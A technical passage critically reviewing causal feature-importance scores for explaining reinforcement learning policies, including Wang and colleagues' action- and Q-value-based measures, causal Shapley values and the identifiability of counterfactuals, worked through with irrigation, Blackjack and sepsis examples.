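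Training does little to constrain a neural network's output in states that it never encounters, so a score may reflect arbitrary behavior in a part of the network that normal driving never uses. Such a score describes the network accurately but may not help explain the action it took on the road.

The reply is right if the question is about the policy in its environment. Someone who asks what would have happened had the car gone further means a car that is also nearer the end. The total effect answers that question, while the direct effect leaves out part of the answer. In the one-step example, someone who relied on the direct effect of S1 to raise the action would increase S1, and the action would fall.

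Neither the direct nor the total effect on the action is enough to answer a question about reward, since a large change in the action can make little difference to the reward. But impossible states are a greater problem when measuring effects on reward than effects on the action. A network that estimates Q-values will still return a number for an impossible state, but no run of the environment passes through that state, so there is no actual future reward to estimate.

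### Splitting a Shapley value in two

One can also report the direct and indirect parts together. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, do this by changing how the other features respond when a group of features C takes its actual values:

v(C) = E[f(X) | do(X_C = x_C)]

This looks like the rule that Janzing and colleagues use, but here the intervention is on the features in the world, so hidden features that depend on the known ones change with them. Heskes and colleagues accept that marginal values are right for explaining the algorithm alone. They object that a root cause that acts only through other features, such as a genetic marker, gets a marginal value of zero, although people often give root causes much of the credit.

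When feature i joins the group C, its contribution has two parts:

direct = E[f(X) with Xᵢ replaced by xᵢ | do(X_C = x_C)] − E[f(X) | do(X_C = x_C)]

indirect = E[f(X) | do(X_C = x_C, Xᵢ = xᵢ)] − E[f(X) with Xᵢ replaced by xᵢ | do(X_C = x_C)]

The direct part is the change in the function's output when the feature takes its actual value and the hidden features keep their old distribution. The indirect part is the further change when the distribution of the hidden features shifts in response. As with any Shapley value, both parts are averaged over all the orders in which the features could be added.

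In the one-step example, Ua averages zero, so we can leave it out when applying the method. With every feature hidden, S2² averages 5, so the average action is −10. If S1 is added before S2, setting S1 to 0.50 raises the action by 0.5 directly. Letting S2 respond then lowers the average of S2² from 5 to 2, which raises the action by another 6. If S2 is added first, it is already fixed at its actual value, so S1 adds only the direct 0.5. Averaging over the orders gives S1 a direct part of 0.5 and an indirect part of 3.

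| Shapley value | S1 | S2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.50 | 8.52 | 9.02 |
| Conditional | 3.33 | 5.69 | 9.02 |
| Causal | 3.50 (0.50 direct, 3.00 indirect) | 5.52 (all direct) | 9.02 |

S3 gets −2.64 in all three versions because it is independent of the other features. The marginal value of S1 includes only its direct part, as marginal values do in general. The conditional value is close to the causal one here, but it isn't a causal effect because it also includes the information S2 carries about S1, as the correlation of −3.24 did.

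The causal Shapley value of S1 is positive, but its total effect was −6.68, because the two scores make different comparisons. The Shapley value compares knowing that S1 is 0.50 with not knowing S1, while the total effect compares S1 at 0.60 with S1 at 0.50. The choice between a direct and a total effect is therefore separate from the choice between a small change and a difference from the average, and either choice can affect the sign of a score.

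Heskes and colleagues give an example where the season affects the temperature and a model predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature alone. Suppose the average temperature is 10°C over the year, 4°C in winter and 15°C in autumn, and the model predicts 10 more rentals for each extra degree. At 13°C, it predicts 30 more rentals than average, whatever the season. Marginal values attribute all 30 to the temperature in both seasons. Causal values reflect that 13°C is warm for winter. They attribute −30 to the season and +60 to the temperature in winter, and +25 to the season and +5 to the temperature in autumn.

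One could instead count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. This gives asymmetric Shapley values, which credit the whole indirect effect to the root cause. In winter, the season would then get −60 and the temperature +90. In autumn, they would get +50 and −20, since 13°C is cool for the time of year. Heskes and colleagues think the choice between the two versions may depend on context.

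One weakness of asymmetric values is that adding a causal arrow with zero strength can change them. Suppose a function returns 1 if exactly one of two independent switches is on. When it returns 1, each switch gets a value of 0.25. Adding a zero-strength arrow from the first switch to the second changes their asymmetric values to 0 and 0.5, even though nothing about the switches has changed. The ordinary causal values stay the same.

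### What each choice costs

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice between conditional and interventional Shapley values a catch-22. They use "interventional" for methods, such as marginal Shapley values, that change a model's inputs without regard to how the features depend on each other.

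These methods have to run the model on unfamiliar inputs. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three features, where the third is always the product of the first two. To find the value of knowing the first two, the method fills in the third from its overall distribution. The resulting combination almost always breaks the rule and was absent from the training data. The explanation then depends partly on how the model extrapolates.

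A dishonest developer can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who built models that discriminated illegally on realistic inputs. The models behaved differently on the artificial inputs that an explanation method generated, so the explanations made the models look fair.

Conditional values avoid unrealistic inputs, but computing them requires a model of how the features relate for every group of known features. The values also depend on which features are listed. Suppose a model has features A and B, and we add C, an exact copy of B. A used to come before B in half of the orders, but now it comes before both B and C in only a third. If A's contribution depends on whether B is known, its score changes even though the model's predictions don't. The car's state has this problem because distance travelled and distance left carry the same information, so the conditional score of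 a third feature, such as speed, could depend on whether the state includes one distance or both.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, argues that people should prefer marginal values because conditional ones treat correlation as causation. For two correlated features, he shows that the conditional value is the average of two asymmetric causal values, one that assumes the first feature causes the second and one that assumes the reverse. In the bicycle example, this averages a world where the season changes the temperature with one where the temperature changes the season. He admits that marginal values can require impossible inputs, such as a child under 16 with a driving licence, but regards this as a less serious, practical problem that one can often reduce.

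Rozenfeld argues convincingly against using conditional values to measure cause. His argument doesn't favour marginal values over causal ones, and he welcomes attempts to add causal knowledge. Causal values require somebody to supply that knowledge, and the data may not be able to confirm it. Heskes and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts hours of sleep from sleep apnoea, a breathing disorder, and ignores obesity. Obesity deserves some credit for the prediction if it and apnoea make each other worse, but none if a genetic predisposition causes both and neither affects the other. These two causal models can fit exactly the same data and still give different scores.

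### When the scores agree

Wang and colleagues state that their score equals saliency when a feature doesn't cause any other feature, the policy is deterministic and there are no noise terms. They add that these conditions may be uncommon in reinforcement learning, because features such as position, velocity and acceleration affect each other.

The paper's example shows that the conditions are stricter than necessary. The two scores agree for S2 and S3, although every variable has noise. The noise in the action only has to stay the same before and after the change. If one compared the recorded action, which includes Ua = −0.23, with a new action computed without noise, the direct score of S1 would be (0.1 + 0.23) / 0.1 = 3.3 instead of 1. A deterministic policy has no such noise, so the problem doesn't arise.

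The two scores can also be equal for a feature that causes other features, as long as the policy doesn't use those other features. If the policy in the example didn't use S2, both scores for S1 would be 1. More generally, direct and total effects are equal whenever the indirect effects add up to zero.

Other pairs of scores agree under different conditions:

- A correlation equals the average total effect if nothing confounds the feature and the action. This is true of S1 but not of S2.
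- The total effect in one case equals the average over all cases if the equations are linear with additive noise, because the noise then cancels out. In the example, squaring S2 prevents this.
- Marginal and conditional Shapley values agree if the features are independent. Rozenfeld says "uncorrelated", but that isn't enough, even for a linear model. If one feature is spread evenly around zero and another is its square, the two are uncorrelated, yet knowing the first reveals the second.
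- Marginal and causal Shapley values agree if no feature causes another, even if the features are correlated because of a common cause outside the state.

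## Causal importance measured by changes in the action or the Q-value

Wang and colleagues measure a feature's causal importance by its absolute total effect on the action in the case at hand, per unit of change in the feature. A second version measures the change in the Q-value instead, because a feature can influence a decision without altering the action. Each version is misleading in some states, and both can depend on how much the feature is changed.

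### The two formulas

Let s be the recorded state, a the recorded action and δ the perturbation size. Suppose feature i had been sᵢ + δ instead of sᵢ. Write s′ for the state that would have resulted, including any change in the features that feature i causes, and a′ for the action the policy would then have taken. The two scores are

action-based importance of feature i = |a′ − a| / δ

Q-value-based importance of feature i = |Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)| / δ

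The calculation has six steps:

1. Recover the noise. For each feature and for the action, subtract the value that its equation gives from the recorded value. The remainder is the noise in this case.
2. Set feature i to sᵢ + δ and ignore its own equation, so that its causes stay as they were.
3. Recompute the features that feature i causes, directly or through other features, and add back their noise from step 1.
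4. Recompute the action from the new state, again with its old noise.
5. Divide the size of the change in the action, or in the Q-value, by δ.
6. Lower the feature by δ instead, repeat steps 3 to 5, and average the two scores. Wang and colleagues note that one could also take the larger of the two.

The first four steps are standard. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls them abduction (step 1), action (step 2) and prediction (steps 3 and 4), where "action" means the intervention, not anything the agent does. The textbook uses these steps to define a counterfactual in a structural causal model, and warns that the answer depends heavily on how the noise enters the equations.

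Suppose a crop grew by 0.080 on a day when its equation, without noise, gives 0.070. In weather where the equation gives 0.050, the crop would have grown by 0.060 if noise adds to growth (0.050 + 0.010), or by 0.057 if noise multiplies it (0.050 × 0.080/0.070). Wang and colleagues assume that noise adds, so they can recover it by subtraction in step 1. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020), which seeks recommendations for individual people, recovers the noise in the same way.

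### One day in the field

The irrigation problem illustrates the steps. On the day when humidity was 0.12, crop weight was 0.44 and radiation was 0.70, the policy set the water to 0.666. To avoid a cycle in the graph, we assume that growth depends on the previous day's water. We also assume that on the previous day the water was 0.50 and the crop weight was 0.36.

The crop grew by 0.0800, and the growth equation without noise gives 0.0686, so the noise contributed 0.0114. With humidity raised to 0.22, the equation gives 0.0693, and adding back the same noise makes the crop weight 0.4407 instead of 0.4400. With the new humidity and crop weight, the policy's action is 0.606, a change of 0.0595, which makes the score 0.595. Lowering humidity to 0.02 gives a score of 0.591, and the two scores average 0.593.

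If crop weight were held fixed, the score would be 0.603. The total effect is slightly smaller because higher humidity also makes the crop a little heavier, and the policy gives heavier crops more water.

The same steps give 1.18 for crop weight and 2.07 for radiation, so the importance vector is [0.59, 1.18, 2.07]. The formula from Wang and colleagues produces rates of change, which need not add up to 1 or to any other meaningful total, although their illustrative vector, [0.8, 0.1, 0.1], looks like a division of the decision into shares.

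### Keeping this case's noise

According to *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023), the calculation gives an associational result ("seeing") if the intervention is left out, and an interventional result ("doing") if the recovery of the noise is left out, because nothing then ties the noise to the recorded case.

Blackjack, a card game where the player tries to get close to 21 without going over, shows the difference between a counterfactual and an average intervention. If the player draws, Wang and colleagues treat the value of the new card as the noise in the next hand. Suppose a player with 12 draws a 5 and reaches 17, and we want to know how much the earlier hand mattered to the next decision. The counterfactual changes the 12 to 13 and keeps the 5, so the player reaches 18. An average intervention also changes the 12 to 13 but redraws the card. In 5 of the 13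 equally likely draws (a 9, 10, jack, queen or king), the player would go over 21 and the game would end before there was another decision to explain.

An average like this can be useful for judging a policy across many games, but Wang and colleagues want to explain one decision.

When several noise values fit the records, Wang and colleagues suggest averaging the counterfactual action over those values before comparing it with the recorded action. This can give a score of 0 even when the action would have changed for every noise value. For example, if the recorded action is 0 and the counterfactual action is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the average is 0. Averaging the sizes of the changes instead would avoid this.

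### When the action does not change

Action-based importance works well for the watering policy because any small change in humidity slightly changes the amount of water. For a policy that chooses from a few actions, both this score and the saliency score are usually zero.

An example from the appendix of Wang and colleagues shows the weaknesses of both scores. It has one time step, two features S1 and S2, and an action a, all between −1 and 1. The reward is

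R = 100 × S2 + a × S1

The best policy is to take a = 1 when S1 ≥ 0 and a = −1 otherwise. S2 has a large effect on the reward, but it adds the same amount whatever the agent does, so the best policy doesn't depend on it. With only one step, the Q-value equals the reward. We assume that neither feature causes the other.

When S1 = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, raising S1 to 0.15 leaves the action at 1, which gives a score of 0. Lowering S1 to −0.05 switches the action to −1, a change of 2, which gives a score of 2 / 0.1 = 20. The average is 10. Changing S2 never changes the action, so S2 scores 0.

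For the Q-value-based score, the part of the reward that depends on S1 starts at 1 × 0.05 = 0.05. Raising S1 by 0.1 increases it to 0.15, a change of 0.10, which gives a score of 1. Lowering S1 by 0.1 leaves it at (−1) × (−0.05) = 0.05, which gives a score of 0. The average score for S1 is therefore 0.5. Moving S2 by 0.1 in either direction changes the reward by 10, so S2 scores 100.

When S1 = 0.2, changing it to 0.3 or 0.1 does not change the action, so the action-based score of S1 is zero. Either change shifts the Q-value by 0.1, so the Q-value-based score is 1.

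| State | Action-based, S1 | Action-based, S2 | Q-value-based, S1 | Q-value-based, S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 = 0.05 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 100 |
| S1 = 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the action-based score correctly identifies S1 as the more important feature. This is true at 0.05 but not at 0.2, where S1, the only feature the policy uses, gets the same score as a feature it does not use. If S1 is spread evenly over its range, this tie occurs in 90% of states.

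Wang and colleagues recognise the general problem. A zero can mean that no causal path runs from the feature to the action, or that δ was too small to push the state over a decision boundary, where the policy switches from one action to another. The score is the same in both cases, so a user who reads zero as "irrelevant" will often be wrong. One can check by increasing δ until the action changes, which shows how much the feature must change to affect the action. This is close to Elashkin and Grumberg's search for the smallest change that alters an action.

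A second difficulty is that subtracting one discrete action from another may be meaningless. Beechey and colleagues make a similar point about averaging discrete actions. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft can fire its left, right or main engine, or do nothing. Numbering these actions 0 to 3 makes a switch from the first to the last count three times as much as a switch from the first to the second, and renumbering them changes the scores. The formula allows any vector norm, so one can instead write each action as a list of four numbers, with a 1 in its own position and 0s elsewhere, which makes all switches count equally.

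### When the Q-value changes but the choice does not

Wang and colleagues introduced the Q-value-based score to deal with these zeros. They argue that Q-values largely determine which action an agent chooses, so an effect on the Q-value is a kind of effect on the decision. The Q-value-based score for S1 is above zero in both states.

But like Iyer and colleagues' object score, it also counts effects that all the actions share, so S2 gets 100. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of crop pests, which reduce the harvest but don't change how much water the policy gives.

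The table also shows a less obvious fault in the Q-value-based score, which is lower for S1 at 0.05, where a small change can switch the action, than at 0.2, where it can't. At a decision boundary, the two best actions have equal Q-values, so switching between them near the boundary barely changes the Q-value. In the example, lowering S1 from 0.05 to −0.05 reverses the agent's behaviour but leaves the reward unchanged. For a policy that always takes the best action, the score can therefore be small where the feature determines the action.

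The 100 is a sensible measure of what affects the reward, but it does not explain why the agent chose 1 rather than −1. Wang and colleagues recommend the action-based score by default and the Q-value-based score as a supplement, although they found the Q-value-based scores more reasonable in Blackjack. The Q-value-based score is most tempting when actions are discrete, but a high score should not by itself count as evidence that the policy uses the feature.

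### Choosing how far to move a feature

Wang and colleagues advise making δ as small as is computationally feasible, which suits a smooth policy. In the one-step example, raising S1 gives a score of 5.88 + 8δ (hence the 6.68 for δ = 0.1), and lowering it gives 5.88 − 8δ. In their sensitivity analysis, the score for S1 is linear in δ, but averaging the two directions, as they say they do elsewhere, gives 5.88 for any δ below about 0.7.

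The advice works badly when actions are discrete, since a very small δ gives zero almost everywhere. Their own appendix warns that too small a perturbation may fail to produce a noticeable change in the action. In the example with the reward 100 × S2 + a × S1, the action-based score of S1 varies with δ as follows, if S1 is spread evenly over its range:

| δ | Score at S1 = 0.05 | Score at S1 = 0.2 | States with a score above zero | Average over all states |
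|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 10% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 1 |

A larger δ reaches the boundary from more states, but the action always changes by 2, so dividing by a larger δ gives a lower score. The average stays at 1, and δ only determines how the importance is spread over the states. An explanation of a single action depends on this spread, and therefore on δ.

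Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated car that either accelerates or brakes as hard as it can. As δ increased, more time steps scored above zero, and the highest score fell. They say scores computed with different δ cannot be meaningfully compared, and that perturbation saliency has the same problem.

To bring the scores closer together, they suggest dividing all of them by the highest score across all features and time steps, which makes the peak 1 for any δ. But dividing doesn't change which states score zero. In the table, S1 = 0.2 would still score 0 with δ = 0.1 and 1 with δ = 0.5. Dividing also makes each score relative to the highest score in its run, so one can't compare scores across runs or policies.

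Wang and colleagues report that in Lunar Lander, the size of the scores and the exact shape of their curves over time varied slightly with δ, but the general trend stayed the same. In Blackjack, the smallest possible change to a hand is 1 and its range is at most 21, so increasing δ had a much larger effect, though the curves kept a similar shape. Wang and colleagues conclude from these similar shapes that the method is robust, but the similarity is weak evidence that the most important feature at a given step remained the most important. The analysis also left out the yes-or-no features, whose values can only be flipped.

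Work on image classifiers gives a reason to check individual cases. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, found that many attribution methods, which score the parts of an input, are highly sensitive to settings that researchers often pick arbitrarily, and that even changing a random seed could change an explanation. The explanations' average accuracy over a dataset did not reveal this, just as the average of 1 in the table does not show that scores for the same state run from 0 to 10.

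The paper by Wang and colleagues is also inconsistent about which δ it used. The experimental details give 0.1 of each feature's range for irrigation and 0.1 after normalization for the car, but the sensitivity analysis gives 0.01 of the range for continuous features in "our experiments". The journal version repeats both figures. The choice hardly matters for the irrigation policy, because humidity scores 0.593 in the worked example with either value. For the car, reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.01 would make the peak about ten times as high and cut the number of steps with a score above zero to roughly a tenth.

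A large δ can also take a feature outside its possible range. The rainfall on the irrigation day was 0.07, so lowering it by 0.1 makes it negative. The equations still return a number, which then counts for half of rainfall's score.

### What the absolute value hides

More humidity makes the policy give less water, and more radiation makes it give more. But the importance scores for humidity (0.59) and radiation (2.07) are both positive, so a farmer who saw only the importance vector couldn't tell in which direction either feature affected the decision. The Q-value-based score also lacks a sign, which would show whether raising the feature is good or bad for the agent.

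Averaging the two directions also loses information. The score of 10 at S1 = 0.05 is the average of 20 for lowering S1 and 0 for raising it. A feature that changed the action by 1 whether it was lowered or raised would also score 10. For S1, the useful explanation is that the agent would have acted differently had S1 been lower, but not had it been higher.

Dropping the absolute value before averaging isn't enough. If the current value of a feature maximizes the action, moving the feature either way lowers the action. The usual signed slope, half the difference between the upper and lower results divided by δ, would then be about zero, making the feature look unimportant. Reporting the two signed changes separately avoids both problems but makes the explanation longer.

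### Measuring the choice instead

Both failures in the two-feature example come from the choice of output. The action is too coarse, and the Q-value of the chosen action includes things that have nothing to do with the choice of action. Better outputs are finer than the action and less affected by those irrelevant things than the Q-value. The same causal procedure works with these outputs, since one can still recompute the caused features first and then measure the new output.

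One such output is the gap between the Q-values of two actions. In the example, the 100 × S2 cancels out:

Q(s, 1) − Q(s, −1) = (100 × S2 + S1) − (100 × S2 − S1) = 2 × S1

The gap changes by 2 per unit of S1 and by 0 per unit of S2, in every state and for every δ. The positive sign for S1 shows that raising it favours action 1. The size of the gap also shows how far S1 can fall before the policy switches. At S1 = 0.2 the gap is 0.4, so at 2 per unit the policy will switch once S1 has fallen by 0.2.

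The gap between Q(s, X) and Q(s, Y) also fits the kind of question people ask, because it compares action X with an explicit alternative Y. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that people answer "Why X?" by answering an implied "Why not Y instead?" They argue that their method suits this because it compares the real case with an altered one, but their formulas compare two states and contain no alternative action. With many actions, the explainer has to choose which Y to use, and the answer may depend on that choice.

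Another option is to measure the change in the probability of the chosen action. If the policy samples its actions from probabilities that vary smoothly with the state, a small δ changes them slightly even when the most likely action stays the same. A policy that always takes the best action has only probabilities of 0 and 1, so it would need artificial ones, such as the shares of Q-values that Puri and colleagues use for specificity. For the actions 1 and −1, the score at S1 = 0.2 with δ = 0.1 would be about 0.48 for S1 and 0 for S2. These shares depend on the scale of the rewards, so multiplying every reward by 10 would raise the score of S1 to about 0.58 without changing the policy.

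Beechey and colleagues use action probabilities without a δ, because Shapley values compare the recorded state with an average over states. If S1 and S2 are independent and uniformly distributed, an agent that knows neither value takes action 1 half the time, and one that knows S1 = 0.2 always takes it. S1 gets 0.5 and S2 gets 0, whether S1 is 0.05 or 0.2. The values also keep their sign. In one of their examples, a vehicle turns right at a junction where a road sign shows a direction and a distance. The direction and the distance each contribute +0.25 to the probability of turning right and −0.25 to the probability of turning left.

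For policies with continuous actions, Beechey and colleagues explain the average action instead, because the probability of any exact action is generally zero. Their approach requires choosing which states to average over instead of choosing δ. It also doesn't show how close the agent was to acting differently, since S1 gets the same 0.5 right next to the boundary as far from it.

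## Learning the causal model the scores depend on

The causal scores so far used equations known in advance. Most environments lack such equations, so Wang and colleagues assume only that the causal graph is known. They fit an equation for each variable to recorded runs of the trained policy, then compute the scores from the fitted equations. Any mistake in the graph or the equations carries over into the scores.

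### What is assumed and what is fitted

The graph contains intra-state arrows, such as the one from humidity to crop weight; policy arrows, from the state to the action; and transition arrows, from one step to the next, such as from yesterday's humidity to today's. The intra-state and transition arrows must come from someone who knows the environment or from a discovery algorithm. For the policy, Wang and colleagues draw an arrow from every state feature to the action and use the fitting to determine which features matter.

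The fitting is ordinary supervised learning, one variable at a time. To learn the equation for crop weight, for example, one trains a model to predict it from its direct causes in the graph. Wang and colleagues used small neural networks in some environments and linear regression in others. Each equation has the form

V = f(parents) + U

where the parents are the direct causes of V, and U is the noise. The function f can have any shape. In the action's equation, U also covers any randomness in the policy.

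Because the noise is simply added, subtraction recovers the only noise value that fits the record, so there is only one counterfactual:

counterfactual V = recorded V + f(new parents) − f(old parents)

The scores depend on how f changes when the parents change, so if f is too high by the same amount everywhere, the error cancels. An equation can predict the records well and still get these changes wrong, especially if some of the parents usually change together.

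### When the noise does not simply add

Additive noise makes little sense for some features. In Blackjack, one feature is 1 if the player has a usable ace (one that can count as 11) and 0 otherwise. Suppose the equation predicts 0.3 and the player has a usable ace, so the noise is 0.7. If a different earlier hand would have raised the prediction to 0.6, adding the same noise gives 1.3 for a feature that can only be 0 or 1.

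The assumption also does more than simplify the arithmetic, because it selects one counterfactual from several that fit the records equally well. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, give an example with a switch T, an outcome Y and noise U spread evenly between 0 and 1:

| | Switch on (T = 1) | Switch off (T = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Y = U | Y = U − 1 |
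| Model 2 | Y = U | Y = −U |

In both models, Y is spread evenly between 0 and 1 when the switch is on, and between −1 and 0 when it is off, so no number of records can distinguish them, and neither can experiments that set the switch. But the models disagree about what would have happened in a particular case. If the switch was off and Y was −0.2, then U was 0.8 in model 1, so Y would have been 0.8 with the switch on. In model 2, U was 0.2, so Y would have been 0.2.

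Only model 1 has additive noise. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that a weaker condition is enough to determine the counterfactual. The condition is that increasing a single noise variable always moves the outcome in the same direction, whatever the values of the causes (the proof also requires some smoothness). Model 2 breaks this condition because more noise raises Y when the switch is on and lowers it when the switch is off. Records can provide evidence against additive noise, for example if the noise in crop growth is larger on dry days, but they can't confirm it, since model 2 produces the same records as an additive model.

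If the assumption of additive noise fails, Wang and colleagues suggest averaging over all the noise values that fit the record, although changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. They also suggest a bidirectional conditional GAN, a type of generative network. One part turns the variable's direct causes and random numbers into a value for the variable, and another works back from the value to the random numbers. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020) had already used generative networks as causal equations, including for medical images.

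These networks can fit more kinds of data, but their counterfactuals are less certain. Suppose two models of crop growth use independent noise variables, U₁ and U₂, which follow the same bell curve. In the first model, growth equals U₁ in both clay and sand. In the second, it equals U₁ in clay and U₂ in sand. Both models fit the same records equally well. But for a crop that grew well in clay, the first model implies that it would have grown equally well in sand, while the second implies that its growth in clay is no guide to its growth in sand. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove a general version of this result, so estimating counterfactuals with several noise variables requires further assumptions about the form of the equations.

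They also propose a practical check, which is to train a second network to fit the data as well as the first while disagreeing with its counterfactuals as much as possible. In a test with one noise variable, the fit got worse as soon as the networks began to disagree, but in a test with two, it stayed good until the disagreement was about as large as the effect of the intervention. The second test had this result even though it used a model whose noise can be recovered exactly from the outcome and its causes. Recovering a single noise value is therefore not enough if the equation that gives it could be wrong. The same check would work for importance scores. If two models fit the trajectories equally well but rank the features differently, the ranking depends on assumptions rather than data.

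### Counterfactuals between discrete states

The same problem arises when a variable takes one of several separate values. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show this with four possible next states, whose probabilities depend on the action:

| Next state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under action a | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
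| Probability under action a′ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The agent took action a and reached state 2. Where would it have ended up under a′?

One way to model the noise is to lay the four probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and pick a random point. If the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, reaching state 2 means the point was between 0.25 and 0.50. Under a′, state 3 occupies that stretch, so the agent would have reached state 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, state 4 occupies that stretch under a′, so the agent would have reached state 4. The order doesn't change the probabilities, so no data can show which order is right.

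The first answer is odd because the outcome moves from state 2 to state 3, even though switching to a′ leaves state 2 as likely as before and makes state 3 less likely. Oberst and Sontag rule this out with an assumption called counterfactual stability. Under this assumption, the outcome can switch to another state only if the change of action multiplies that state's probability by a larger factor than the observed state's. The factor is 1 for state 2, 0.83 for state 3 and 2.5 for state 4, so the outcome can switch only to state 4.

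Their Gumbel-max model meets this condition. It draws a separate noise value gⱼ for each state from a Gumbel distribution, and the next state is the one with the highest total:

next state = the j that maximizes log pⱼ + gⱼ

To find the counterfactual, one samples sets of noise values that would have produced the observed state, replaces the probabilities with those for a′, and finds the new maximum. In the example, this gives a third answer from the same table of probabilities, in which the agent would still have reached state 2 with probability 0.77 and would have reached state 4 with probability 0.23.

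*Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) uses the Gumbel-max model to explain decisions, but stability is only an assumption about which counterfactuals seem reasonable. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) instead chooses the model by a measurable criterion, such as how much its estimates of treatment effects vary. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) argues that Gumbel-max is the only possible model if the outcome comes from a Thurstone process, in which each option has a fixed score plus random noise and the highest total wins. This process naturally describes a policy that samples its actions, but it is harder to see why cards or weather should work this way.

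Another approach, taken in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), is to compute the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities across all causal models that match the known transition probabilities. Without further assumptions, this range is often too wide to be useful. In the paper's example, it runs from 0 to 1 for each of states 2, 3 and 4. The method therefore also assumes counterfactual stability and that observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual.

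Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, also allow for errors in the transition probabilities, which are usually estimated from a limited number of records. In their example, a different dose at one step would have prevented a bad outcome for a patient with sepsis under the best estimate of the probabilities, but not under other estimates that the data also support. Their method widens the range to cover uncertainty about both the probabilities and the causal model. It bounds the results of changing actions, not the importance of features, but a range for each feature's score would be useful for the same reason.

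### Can features of one state cause each other?

The method needs intra-state arrows because, without them, the causal score of every current feature would equal its saliency score. A standard Markov decision process has no such arrows, since its transition function takes the previous state and action and gives all the features of the next state at once.

Wang and colleagues' defence is that altering a feature by hand should also change whatever depends on it in the real world. This makes sense if a time step is long enough for one feature to affect another before the policy acts. In a day, for example, rain can wet the soil and the wet soil can feed the crop. The defence is weaker when a step lasts a fraction of a second, because the effect may not arrive until the next step.

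The transition function also doesn't determine which intra-state arrows exist. In the crop example, today's humidity is exactly 0.3 × yesterday's humidity + 0.7 × rainfall. The growth equation could contain either today's humidity or this expression, and the records would be identical. But changing today's humidity changes the crop only in the first version, because in the second the arrows run to the crop directly from rainfall and yesterday's humidity.

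In the irrigation example, the choice only changes the humidity score from 0.593 to 0.603. But in the one-step example, the arrow from S1 to S2 accounted for the entire difference between scores of 6.68 and 1. For the field, we can choose the first version because we know that plants draw water from the soil, or we can test it by wetting the soil without rain. In an unfamiliar environment, we may not be able to do either.

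### Errors in the fitted equations

Even with the right graph, the trajectories may lack the data needed to fit the equations. A trained policy visits only the states that its own actions lead to, but the scores concern altered states, where the fitted equations may have to extrapolate. A deterministic policy also takes only one action in each state, so its trajectories don't show the effects of other actions there. If the next state depends on the whole current state, a flexible equation can assign the action's effect to the state features and still predict equally well. This would distort the scores of earlier actions in particular.

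Hidden common causes are another source of error. Suppose warm weather raises humidity and speeds up crop growth, but nobody records the temperature. The fitted effect of humidity on crop weight would then include some of the effect of temperature, distorting the estimated total effect of humidity on the action. *Learning Structural Causal Models through Deep Generative Models* (2024) describes models that represent a hidden common cause by letting the noise terms of two variables depend on each other. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023) proves that the data can still determine the counterfactuals in three common causal structures with hidden causes, but only if the graph is known and the equations belong to a restricted class.

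The policy arrows are safer because a policy that receives only the state can react to the temperature only through the state, so temperature can't confound the relation between the state and the action. Records of human decisions lack this protection because, as *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* points out, doctors may act on a severe condition that they sense but nobody has recorded.

Oberst and Sontag constructed an example in which hidden variables lead a model to wrong predictions with high confidence. They simulated patients with sepsis, some of whom had diabetes, and recorded 1,000 of them under a good treatment policy. They then removed glucose and diabetes from the records, fitted a Markov decision process to the rest, and trained a new policy on that model. Two standard evaluation methods and the Gumbel-max counterfactuals all rated the new policy above the original, but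 it did much worse in the simulator. About 10% of the recorded patients had died but, according to the fitted model, would probably have lived under the new policy.

In one such case, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The records omitted glucose, and in them, stopping treatment when the other three vital signs were normal had usually led to discharge, so the model predicted a quick recovery. The false counterfactuals were still useful because they directed attention to patients whose full charts would reveal the mistake, which gives a reader much more to check than a list of importance scores does.

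### A copy in place of the policy

Wang and colleagues assume that the policy is available, so the action's equation does not need to be fitted. One can run the policy on the altered state and record the action. But they describe learning this equation from data like the others, in which case the scores would explain a learned copy of the policy.

A copy can match every recorded action and still depend on different features from the actual policy. In the car example, distance travelled and distance left always add up to 1,000 metres, so "brake when 50 metres are left" and "brake after 950 metres" give the same actions. A copy could learn either rule or a mixture, and its direct scores for the two distances would depend on which it learned. Running the actual policy on altered inputs would show which distance the policy uses.

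Wang and colleagues don't make clear whether they used a fitted copy of the policy for the car. They say they learned the equations by linear regression because the car's dynamics are linear. But the car's policy is not linear, since it switches between full acceleration and full braking. If the action's equation were linear too, each feature would have the same score at every step. The reported scores are instead zero for most of the trip and peak at 0.502 around the switch, so Wang and colleagues presumably used the policy itself or a nonlinear copy for the action.

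Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect causal model biases the scores, and suggest reporting the explanation's uncertainty alongside the scores. This would require separating randomness in the environment from ignorance about the model. Doing so would help with states the policy rarely visits, where several fitted models are likely to disagree, but it would not reveal a wrong assumption that all the models share, such as an arrow missing from the causal graph.

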